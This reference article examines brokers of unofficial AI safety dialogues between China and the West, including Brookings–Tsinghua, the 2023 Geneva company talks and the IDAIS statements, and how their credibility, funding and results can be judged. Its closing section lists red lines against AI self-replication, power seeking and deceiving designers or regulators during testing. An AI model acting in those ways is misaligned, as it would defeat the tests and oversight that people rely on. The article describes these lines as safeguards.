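# Brokers between Chinese and Western AI safety communities: credibility, political risk and results

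## What the brokers do and whose trust they need

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or their developers lose control of them. The United States and China are among the leaders in building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and researchers in both countries work on its risks. But their governments are rivals, and the researchers seldom meet unless somebody arranges it. Brokers are the organizations and people that arrange contact, translation or joint work between Chinese and Western AI safety researchers.

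The US and Chinese governments sometimes discuss AI directly, but not reliably. Officials held their first bilateral talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They did not formally discuss AI risks again for about two years, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, until Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to set up a new dialogue. In the meantime, brokers kept unofficial meetings going.

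### Why contact needs an intermediary

Language is the most obvious obstacle, and a good interpreter removes only part of it. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that reports on Chinese AI safety work in English, explains in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that the Chinese term for AI safety therefore also covers protecting AI systems from theft and attack. Several Chinese industry bodies that set up *anquan* committees were mostly concerned with data security and with what chatbots may output. A Western reader may therefore take a Chinese promise of more "AI safety" to mean tests for loss of control when the speaker meant content rules. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) advise organizers to hire translators and draw up glossaries of key terms, and suggest that writing the glossary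 could be a first joint project.

Outsiders also struggle to know whom to contact in China. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan describes the Chinese agencies that deal with AI, but warns that parts of his account are informed speculation because their turf wars are hard to follow from outside. Personal ties don't solve this problem. Concordia AI's 2024 survey of China–Western dialogues found that participants were mostly foreign-policy and military experts, with fewer academic scientists, company representatives or specialists in biosecurity and cybersecurity. For official talks, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts, a lesson they draw from the stalled Geneva meeting.

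Travel is another obstacle, because either government can prevent someone from attending a meeting by refusing a visa or permission to go abroad. Meeting in Washington or Beijing also gives one side the advantage of hosting. Guest and colleagues name Singapore and Switzerland as countries on fairly good terms with both governments.

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who writes on AI safety talks, lists cases in which the rivalry between the US and China disrupted official channels. China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Unofficial talks can outlast such episodes because neither government has to defend them. They also don't need much trust to begin. Edelman,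 a participant in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, told a Brookings interviewer in July 2026 that the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

Guest and colleagues list the practical tasks of a broker who organizes a closed meeting. The organizer finds money that neither side regards as partisan, picks guests who will engage constructively, and decides whether to publish their names. Withholding the names makes it easier to attend and speak freely, but it also makes the event less credible to outsiders. Most such meetings need a confidentiality rule, usually the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they heard but may not attribute it to anyone. Facilitators step in when people talk past each other, and split a deadlocked meeting into working groups. Afterwards the organizer may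 publish a short account of the meeting. If American and Chinese developers each believe the other will ignore safety measures, both have an excuse to do nothing. A public record that experts in both countries share concerns about safety weakens that excuse. These recommendations rest on comparable past events, the literature on unofficial diplomacy and the writers' own experience, so they are informed advice rather than tested findings.

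### Tracks and kinds of broker

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, such as the Geneva meeting. Track 1.5 talks are unofficial, but some officials attend. For example, MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks among the participants in an August 2026 meeting in Beijing, with the Asia Society on the American side. Track 2 talks are among people who do not represent governments.

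Participants in Track 2 talks speak in a personal capacity, but they may know ministers well. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to be closer to their government, on average, than the American participants are to theirs. They cite the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops frontier models and receives funding from the central government and the city of Beijing. These ties may limit what Chinese participants can say, and they affect how others interpret it. Soviet participants in the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists on nuclear weapons, also had closer ties to their state than the Americans had to theirs, yet few people would now say that the Americans should have stayed away.

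Five kinds of broker appear in the cases that follow.

- Think tanks run closed dialogues on policy. Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have convened experts on AI in national security since about 2019.
- Conveners of scientists bring senior researchers together to agree on public statements. The main example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which held its first meeting in October 2023.
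- Beijing-based organizations work from inside China. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, introduces her employer, Concordia AI, as a "Beijing based social enterprise".
- Officially backed networks give foreign institutes a Chinese address to write to. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, as China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries.
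- Third-country hosts supply ground that belongs to neither side. Thailand was the setting in May 2024, when, as DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) recounts, American and Chinese experts with close government ties met there at about the time of the official talks in Geneva.

The kinds overlap. A think tank may meet in a third country, and a Beijing organization may supply guests to a meeting of scientists.

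### How many dialogues there are

The usual figures come from Concordia AI, whose May 2024 report counted 8 Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, 2 of them mainly on frontier AI safety and governance. For comparison, it put the number of US–China dialogues on all subjects at more than 40. The report seems to count series of meetings rather than individual meetings, since it lists IDAIS as one dialogue although IDAIS had already met twice by then.

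The later figure is 12. Kimmel, writing in September 2026, attributes it to Concordia AI, and it is tempting to set it beside the 8 and report growth of one half. The two numbers do not clearly measure the same thing. Kimmel's 12 are "Track IIs", with no mention of Track 1.5. He introduces them while discussing the two years since the last official talks, whereas the earlier count began in 2022. He also describes them as dialogues that brought critical AI safety risks to light, which could mean all talks on AI or only the safety-centred ones. In the second case the proper comparison is with 2, and the growth would be sixfold. He gives no definition that would settle it. (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced a new edition of its annual report in July 2026, which may be where the number comes from.)

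The claim that the number of dialogues has grown is easier to accept. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, wrote in a September 2026 article for Tsinghua CISS that Track 2 dialogues keep increasing and that the main obstacle to progress is now more political than technical. She helps run one of those dialogues, so she is well placed to know but also has a stake in the answer.

### What reassures one side alarms the other

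A broker's most useful assets, such as access to officials, tend to make some people trust it less. A Beijing organization that can get a ministry to read its reports or bring a government adviser to a workshop is useful to foreign partners. Without such access, it can offer them little beyond translation. In Washington, the same access looks like a sign of government control. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, counts Concordia AI among the "well-connected groups" that amplify China's regulations and promises on AI safety, and urges readers to measure those promises against unresolved safety failures. It criticizes Concordia AI's emphasis and closeness to power but does not accuse it of getting its facts wrong.

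Foreign money has the opposite effect. A grant from a Western foundation would reassure a reader in Washington who worries about Chinese state influence, but in Beijing it raises the question of what the funder wants in return. China's Overseas NGO law, in force since 2017, also restricts how foreign non-profits may work and spend money on the mainland. No source of funds is neutral to everyone. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), by Hass and Kahl, discloses that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has drawn on funding from the Berggruen Institute, an American philanthropy, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian one. Neither is Chinese, though their money is about as close to neutral as such funding gets.

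People often confuse three terms that come up when Americans voice this suspicion. An influence operation is a campaign, usually with a hidden sponsor, to shift another country's opinion or policy. A Chinese professor who argues under her own name for a treaty on AI is engaged in open advocacy, even if her government fully agrees with her. United front work is the Chinese Communist Party's effort to win over people and groups outside the Party, at home and abroad. It is much broader than covert campaigning and can include ordinary hospitality, so the label is easy to apply and hard to get rid of. A person can be a target without knowing it, and contact alone does not show that the effort succeeded.

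The third term is the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department and disclose the relationship, but does not ban the work. The principal can be a foreign government, company or association. The Act exempts genuine academic and scientific activity, and American think tanks take care to stay within that exemption. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of Chinese AI as a security threat by the Washington think tank CNAS, includes a notice that CNAS will not advocate for any entity, limits work funded from outside the US to scholarship and research, and names its donors every year.

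### Credibility and political risk

People who say they don't trust a broker may doubt its credibility, fear the political risk, or both. Credibility depends on whether the broker's reports are accurate and its motives are the ones it states. Political risk is what can happen to the broker, its staff and its guests even if the reports are accurate and the motives honest. Better evidence can repair credibility, but it will not protect a researcher whose employer objects to a photograph of her at a conference.

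Guest and colleagues describe the second problem, which is that outsiders may see participants as dealing improperly with adversaries, damaging their careers or reputations. Officials may mistake a private meeting for an unauthorized attempt at foreign policy and retaliate. The people most exposed are those who care about safety, so a badly run dialogue can weaken the group it was meant to help. Inviting participants from several other countries may make the dialogue look less like a US–China deal.

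Official wariness is partly justified, because even an honest broker can do damage. Guest and Williams (2024) describe two risks in *Topics for track IIs*. First, talks can spread knowledge of how to build stronger systems, since some safety techniques also make models more useful. The standard example is training a model on human ratings of its answers, which makes the model easier to steer for good or bad purposes. Second, talks can reveal how capable a country's systems are, either because a participant offers the information to build trust or because it slips out in a discussion of research priorities. Guest and Williams propose choosing topics carefully to reduce these risks. They consider it fairly safe to discuss lessons from outside audits of models, or red lines, the capabilities or behaviours that no AI system should be allowed to have or show. They concede that this will not satisfy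 everyone, because some US policymakers object that Washington has to make concessions just to get a dialogue.

Even sincere brokers can be too hopeful, which makes them less credible. Kimmel asked veterans of official US–China dialogues and people active in Track 2 work on AI safety to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. Both groups broadly thought cooperation valuable, but the veterans gave better than even odds of a productive dialogue to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic on nearly everything. Kimmel does not report how many people answered, and the veterans' lower ratings may reflect fatigue. Still, a broker's estimate of what talks can achieve deserves some discount.

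### Three questions and four levels of result

Three questions help compare brokers as different as a Washington think tank and a Chinese state-backed network: who funds them, who can forbid them to publish, travel or meet, and which of their published findings were unwelcome to either group.

Of these tests, the hardest to fake is whether a broker publishes what its own authorities would rather not read, because doing so means accepting some risk for the sake of accuracy. A donor list is little evidence of editorial freedom, and nearly every organization has someone who can shut it down. Concordia AI's 2024 report passed this test in a mild way when it noted that China had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in the preceding six months and that ethics work inside Chinese companies remained largely opaque. Organizers of closed meetings often publish too little to be judged this way,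 so their funding and who controls them matter more.

Results need a yardstick too, since organizers naturally count a well-attended meeting as a success. The scale here has four levels:

1. Contact made. People who had no channel to each other now have one.
2. A text agreed. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) is a clear case: former officials and experts met off the record in Beijing for four days in October 2025 and came out with a joint document.
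3. Practice changed in a laboratory or institute, for instance when a developer adopts a test that it would not otherwise have run.
4. An act by a government, such as a rule, a joint statement or a working hotline.

Both yardsticks were devised for this reference, and neither is standard in the study of diplomacy. The difference between the second level, a text, and the third, changed practice, is easy to miss. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy released two standards for testing the security of generative AI, which staff of Chinese and Western companies, including Ant Group, Baidu, OpenAI and Google, had helped to write or review. Those standards reach the third level only when a company runs the tests because of them.

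At the fourth level, it is hard to tell who caused what. In late 2024 the US and Chinese governments agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's newsletter credits the official Geneva talks, but Brookings and Tsinghua had by then been discussing AI and national security for five years. The timing alone doesn't show how much each set of talks contributed.

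## Closed-door dialogues: Brookings–Tsinghua and the Geneva company talks

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, grew out of the World Peace Forum, which Tsinghua hosted in Beijing in July 2019 and which included a session on AI governance. Afterwards, visitors from Brookings asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chairs CISS, whether the two institutions could hold a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian of CISS gave this account in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public webinar at which members of both teams described their work. The first round took place in October 2019.

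Chris Meserole, one of the Americans behind the idea, recalled that by 2018 people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race, but the two countries barely discussed it with each other. His team feared that each country would build up military AI without knowing what the other intended, and that the two might drift into a conflict neither wanted. The team started with two countries rather than a global forum because, as Meserole read the history, norms on nuclear weapons had emerged first between the superpowers and then spread.

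Fu had also chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Her American counterpart was John Allen, then president of Brookings. Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* describes him as a retired four-star Marine general and former head of NATO forces in Afghanistan. Fu also argued publicly for the ideas she was exploring in the private talks. In December 2020, the South China Morning Post reported her telling a Tsinghua forum that experts thought the weaponization of AI was inevitable, so countries should set up an inclusive international committee to work out norms. According to AI Safety in China, she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. She has also been involved in CnAISDA, China's officially backed safety network.

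Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the dialogue, gave a slightly different account of its origin. At the webinar, he traced it to an earlier conversation he had with "a very senior leader", whom he did not name. Both accounts may be true. Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense who by then led the American team, said the dialogue would not be possible without Minderoo's support.

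### What the teams discussed and published

The first three rounds each lasted a day. The teams met in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and by video in October 2020. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, then published an essay each. Allen listed the four subjects on the table:

- whether some targets or places should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons;
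- how human oversight and the rule of proportionate force could prevent accidental escalation;
- whether to restrict the data used to train such weapons, or to ban attacks that corrupt it;
- what part the two countries should play in setting international norms.

Both teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight or control. They also wanted more testing, because machine-learning systems can fail in unexpected ways. The Chinese team proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, to clarify where a human must be involved. Allen noted that these were the views of the experts and not necessarily of their governments.

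The meetings continued through the pandemic. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Co-Hosts US-China Artificial Intelligence Dialogue on Security Round V* records more than 20 participants at a video session in October 2021. By January 2025 the teams had held eleven rounds, with a twelfth planned for Munich the next month.

The publications have become more specific over time. The teams' glossary of AI terms came out in August 2024. Members of both delegations later contributed to the paper *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, in which the lead author, Sisson, breaks a crisis caused by AI into four phases and compares ways to decide which dangers to tackle first. One method multiplies the probability of an event by its seriousness. Sisson points out that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability, so she also considers counting foreseeable scenarios or starting with the systems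 closest to deployment.

### How the participants came to trust each other

Meserole described what helped the teams trust each other while their governments did not. They agreed to stay out of public view, at least initially. He remembered that they published nothing for a few years, though the essays by Fu and Allen appeared after about fourteen months. Either way, participants had time to try out ideas without defending them at home.

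Before the early rounds, the two teams exchanged memos on set topics. Meserole thought the most useful memos covered failure modes, the ways AI systems go wrong, because they showed that experts in both countries understood the dangers. He believes this helped counter calls to rush military AI into service, but he did not name any weapons programme that changed as a result.

Dinners and side conversations mattered too. The teams had met twice in person before the pandemic, and Meserole thought that knowing each other helped greatly once the talks moved to video. Many of the same people have stayed. Xiao attended the first round and was still speaking for the dialogue in 2026, although Kahl had by then replaced Allen as head of the American team. Xiao said CISS also draws on a pool of 20 to 30 Chinese experts, who hold their own meetings between rounds and don't all attend every session.

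Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, designed war games to get people away from prepared statements. The early ones were short hypothetical cases, such as an AI-enabled weapon firing by accident, written so that nobody could tell whether China or the United States had made the mistake. Later, when the delegations met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two delegations also took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider found that the dangers each delegation chose showed what it feared most.

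The glossary came out of a more basic problem. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in 2023, said that everyone agreed on the need to manage AI risks but kept having to ask which risks they meant. The teams were encouraged by the five recognized nuclear powers, which had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of work. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams compared definitions each government's agencies had already published, rather than trying to write shared ones. They began with six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". This was easier than negotiating a common text, and it showed officials more about where the two governments differed.

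Former officials are useful in such talks because they know what serving officials can do with an idea. R. David Edelman, a former US official who has taken part for seven years, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have no time for a hundred hours of dialogue or a 50-page study of every issue, so they rely on outsiders to work through the options. Governments can then adopt or ignore an idea, he said, and have "total deniability" about what the outsiders agreed. He suggested that Track 2 participants may bring better ideas than diplomats, but did not claim that they have better access. Other former officials have done similar work in smaller groups. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, who had served on the National Security Council staff, and Beall, who had directed AI strategy at a Pentagon centre, describe testing frameworks and building relationships in Shanghai and Beijing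 before the 2026 summit.

All of this comes from people with an interest in the dialogue's reputation, but some of their public statements are awkward for one government or the other. Schneider told the webinar, with Chinese colleagues on the panel, that Washington had published policies on military AI while the American team was still waiting for comparable public statements from China. Sun Chenghao, a member of the Chinese delegation, wrote in the paper with Sisson that in many systems supposedly under human control, people give formal approval but have little real chance to intervene. That criticism applies to any military that advertises human control, including China's. These criticisms are mild, but they are some evidence on the test of whether a broker publishes what its own authorities would rather not read.

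Xiao thought the dialogue had met its original aims of opening a channel and building trust among the experts. But she also thought tension between the governments had made progress difficult and somewhat limited, with each new round of sanctions making meetings harder. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, said in the 2026 interview that some meetings seem to achieve nothing and then the work suddenly moves ahead. That may well be true, but it makes it hard to tell when such a dialogue has failed.

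By mid-2026 Edelman was concerned about more than the weapons discussed in the first rounds. He said that both countries worried about non-state actors using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He also thought it important that people in Beijing now said AI was moving too fast for their own government to keep up, a complaint he had heard in Washington for years.

### Did the dialogue help produce the nuclear statement?

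The strongest claim made for the dialogue is that it contributed to a statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary included the same point, according to Dawn. The two governments had never said this together before. If the dialogue contributed at all, the statement counts as an act by governments, the highest level on the four-level scale of results.

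The order of events was roughly this:

- **2022:** The United States commits itself to human control over nuclear weapons, as RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, recounts.
- **November 2023:** Biden and Xi meet at Woodside, California, and endorse official talks on AI. They do not agree on the nuclear point.
- **April 2024:** Hass and Kahl report in *Laying the groundwork* that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams share an understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons.
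- **May 2024:** A State Department official urges China to match the American commitment. Officials hold their AI talks in Geneva, and another Track 2 group meets in Thailand, as DefenseScoop reported.
- **Around September 2024:** China declines to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul that rules out AI in nuclear launches, according to a reporter who asked about it in Lima.
- **November 2024:** Biden and Xi make the statement.

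Kahl drew the connection cautiously, claiming only that the dialogue reached agreement first. He told the webinar that human control of nuclear launches was one of the areas of agreement to emerge from the dialogue, and that the team was proud to see the presidents endorse it. Forrest went further and said the progress came from the publication of the glossary. This seems unlikely, because none of the first six terms is specifically nuclear and the glossary appeared shortly before China turned down the Seoul text.

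The White House did not credit the dialogue. According to its readout, the leaders were building on their official AI talks and on their support for each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. Reporters twice asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, why Beijing had agreed. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he replied that he could not speak to China's decision-making, and added only that the two sides had reached the agreement since Woodside.

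Concordia AI's newsletter credits the Geneva talks between officials, but people who know those talks disagree about how well they went. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) called the discussion candid and constructive. In the 2026 interview, Hass called it "shambolic" and said the delegations had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. If he is right, a single bad meeting is a weak explanation for the sentence agreed in Lima six months later. But Hass helps run the other channel, and officials presumably kept talking after Geneva to negotiate that sentence.

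Washington had held its position since 2022, so the dialogue can't have persuaded it to adopt that position. Kahl, who had served in Biden's Pentagon, may have presented the American view at the dialogue. Beijing was the government that changed course, agreeing in November to something it had apparently refused in Seoul two months earlier. Fu and her colleagues could have told officials that American experts meant the principle seriously and were not using it as a trap, but even if they did, it may have made no difference. China may have objected to other parts of the Seoul text, or preferred to make the commitment directly to Washington. The statement also required little of either government, since Sullivan himself said that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI.

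Alternatively, the dialogue may have contributed indirectly. A writer for the website China-US Focus credits Track 2 talks with laying a foundation for official talks on AI, and names the Brookings–Tsinghua project as one of the earliest. If those official talks then led to the Lima statement, Concordia AI and Brookings could both be partly right.

A briefing from CISS to the foreign ministry or the military, written between the experts' agreement and the Lima meeting, would be stronger evidence than the dates. So would testimony from a Chinese negotiator about what the objections had been and who had answered them. The wording doesn't help, because anyone stating the principle would write something similar. We can infer little either way from official silence, since governments value Track 2 talks partly because they can deny any connection with them.

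Public information indicates that the dialogue's participants had reached a shared understanding on the nuclear point at least seven months before the presidents did, and that the dialogue had a plausible route to Chinese officials through Fu. The agreed text is a real achievement. The dialogue may also have contributed to the governments' decision, but that remains a reasonable guess.

The participants have since tried to build on the statement. In the paper with Sisson, Kahl proposes adding a pledge by both countries not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications. He also suggests that the two militaries give advance notice of exercises involving AI-enabled systems, such as drone swarms, and exchange testing principles without having to reveal their code.

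### The Geneva company talks of 2023

On 11 January 2024 the Financial Times reported that American AI companies had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024) gives the fullest retelling of that report. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met people from Tsinghua and other institutions backed by the Chinese state. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization, brokered the talks. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* describes it as a specialist in conflict regions, an unusual background for brokering AI talks.

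Participants said they had discussed the technology's risks and ways to encourage investment in safety research. Their longer-term aim was to find a scientific path to developing more advanced AI safely. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* quotes one of the Financial Times' sources, who argued that international AI safety standards were impossible unless this group of actors agreed, and that others would be easier to bring in once it did.

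However, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of China's biggest AI developers, did not take part. Google DeepMind received a briefing on the talks but did not attend. The Western participants could change how their own companies tested models, while the Chinese participants could mostly only advise. A reciprocal promise about laboratory practice would have required Chinese developers to take part. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, an Oxford report, recommends that international industry groups either admit Chinese companies to existing dialogues or set up separate ones with them.

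Accounts of the governments' role also differ. Firstpost wrote that the meetings had the support of the White House and of British and Chinese officials. Il Sole 24 Ore wrote only that the organizers had briefed those governments beforehand. Both accounts come from one unnamed negotiator. The weaker claim is safer to rely on, because officials can be briefed on talks without supporting them. The Chinese embassy in London told the Financial Times in general terms that China supported efforts to discuss AI governance.

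Neither outlet names a funder. This is a serious omission for a broker. With Brookings, at least, readers know which foundations to look up.

The talks clearly brought together people who might not otherwise have met. Firstpost adds that they contributed to a UN Security Council meeting on AI in July 2023 and the British AI summit that November. The Security Council claim is hard to believe, because the first Geneva meeting took place that same July. No agreed text has appeared. The organizers planned further talks on how to align AI systems with laws and social norms, but no participant appears to have confirmed that these took place. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua all declined to comment on the first two meetings.

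### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Secrecy helps people speak freely and lets them drop a position without being accused of backing down. Hass and Kahl write in *Laying the groundwork* that the teams also worked quietly in part to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. If each round had made headlines, officials would have had to endorse or disown the experts' ideas before the ideas were ready.

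Secrecy mostly disadvantages outsiders, who have to take the organizers' word for what happened. When the press reveals a private meeting, its organizers also lose the chance to explain it first. Cohen (2024), in *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*, called the Geneva meetings "covert" and described Tsinghua as backed by the Chinese Communist Party. The article relied on the same Financial Times report as the friendlier coverage, and much of the difference was in word choice. Il Sole 24 Ore's headline announced a summit between US and Chinese companies, although the best-known Chinese companies had stayed away. Because every named participant refused to comment, such mistakes were likely to go uncorrected.

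The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue avoided most of this because its organizers never hid its existence, so a hostile writer could object to it but could hardly claim to have uncovered it. Tsinghua CISS's *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (2020) appeared the day after that meeting and named Fu and Allen as the leaders. The organizers kept the discussions confidential until they chose to describe them.

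Organizers can disclose more than this and still keep discussions private. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations listed both delegations when it published the consensus text from its digital-economy dialogue, so readers can see who agreed to the text but not what each person said. A first meeting on a sensitive subject may need to keep names private, but that is harder to justify after several rounds. The Shaikh Group could probably have announced its meetings, funders and general subject without revealing anyone's remarks.

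Governments face a similar choice about how much to reveal to each other. At a Brookings event on 6 October 2026, Kyle Chan, a fellow at its China centre, proposed "selective sharing" as a first step. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he suggested that the two governments exchange limited information about worrying AI incidents, including information already public, and leave detailed disclosure rules until later. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams took a similar approach to their glossary, comparing published definitions before attempting anything harder.

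Chan also stressed that the official channel matters because it shows Chinese participants that their leaders approve of the subject. He hoped the governments' next exchange, planned for November, would lead to a regular, structured dialogue and a way to communicate about AI incidents that cross borders, and he thought both were feasible. China Daily, a state newspaper, has its own reasons to emphasise official approval. But Chan's point fits Edelman's remark about Track 2 that experts can prepare ideas for years but only governments can act on them.

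## Scientists' joint statements: the International Dialogues on AI Safety and the Singapore Consensus

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), senior scientists from China and the West meet for a few days, agree on a statement and publish it under their own names. They did this five times between October 2023 and April 2026. Brookings and Tsinghua, by contrast, waited more than a year before publishing anything about their talks.

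Four scientists convened the first meeting. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). All four also attended the fifth meeting, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

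### Who runs the series and who pays for it

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organization in Berkeley, organized the first meeting with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the research group that Russell founded, and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts private conferences near Oxford. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), FAR.AI's announcement, gives the purpose as building a shared understanding of the risks and informing talks between governments.

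Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped develop that meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the Forum began as a project of FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as an American non-profit that also researches AI governance, runs workshops and advises other organizations.

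IDAIS states that the Forum accepts no money from corporate AI labs. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, because the scientists ask governments to regulate those labs, but the statement doesn't identify the Forum's donors. Guest and colleagues note that the Cold War Pugwash Conferences seem to have lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism. Heide co-wrote the report that makes this point, so the Forum knows the risk. Naming its donors would strengthen its position.

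In China, the Forum has co-hosted meetings with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. Partners like these can get Chinese officials to attend. They also give the authorities an easy way to stop a meeting, since a partly government-funded academy can hardly go ahead against the government's wishes. None of the five meetings took place in the United States.

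### Five statements, from Oxford to London

The details of the first four meetings below come from the organizers. Those of the fifth come from Tsinghua AIR's Chinese-language report, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

| Meeting | Date | Hosts | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park) | October 2023 | FAR.AI, CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | The case for joint action |
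| Beijing | March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, BAAI | Red lines |
| Venice | September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Enforcement and verification |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems |
| London (Royal Society) | April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled attacks |

Shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, nineteen people signed the Oxford statement. Four of them worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of BAAI. They and their Western colleagues wrote that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. They wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, to monitor large data centres and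 to require independent audits. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. They also asked for red lines, with immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, but did not yet say where the lines should be.

CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the statement in both languages, with small differences. In the English version, developers "should" satisfy regulators that their systems will not cross a red line, while in the Chinese they must (必须) prove this to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds more like a licence. AI safety is a "global public good" in English and 共同利益, closer to "common interest", in Chinese. The general direction is the same, but signatories saw slightly different demands depending on which version they read.

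The Beijing meeting had a more balanced list of names. By the organizers' list, 13 of its 25 signatories came from Chinese institutions or companies. They included Fu Ying, who leads the Chinese side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined on the Western side. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five lines:

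1. Replication or improvement. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.
2. Power seeking. No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
3. Weapons. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
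4. Cyberattacks. No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Deception. No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The other four lines depend on the fifth, because a laboratory can only find out whether a model would copy itself or attack a bank by testing it, and the tests are useless if the model can reliably hide what it would do.

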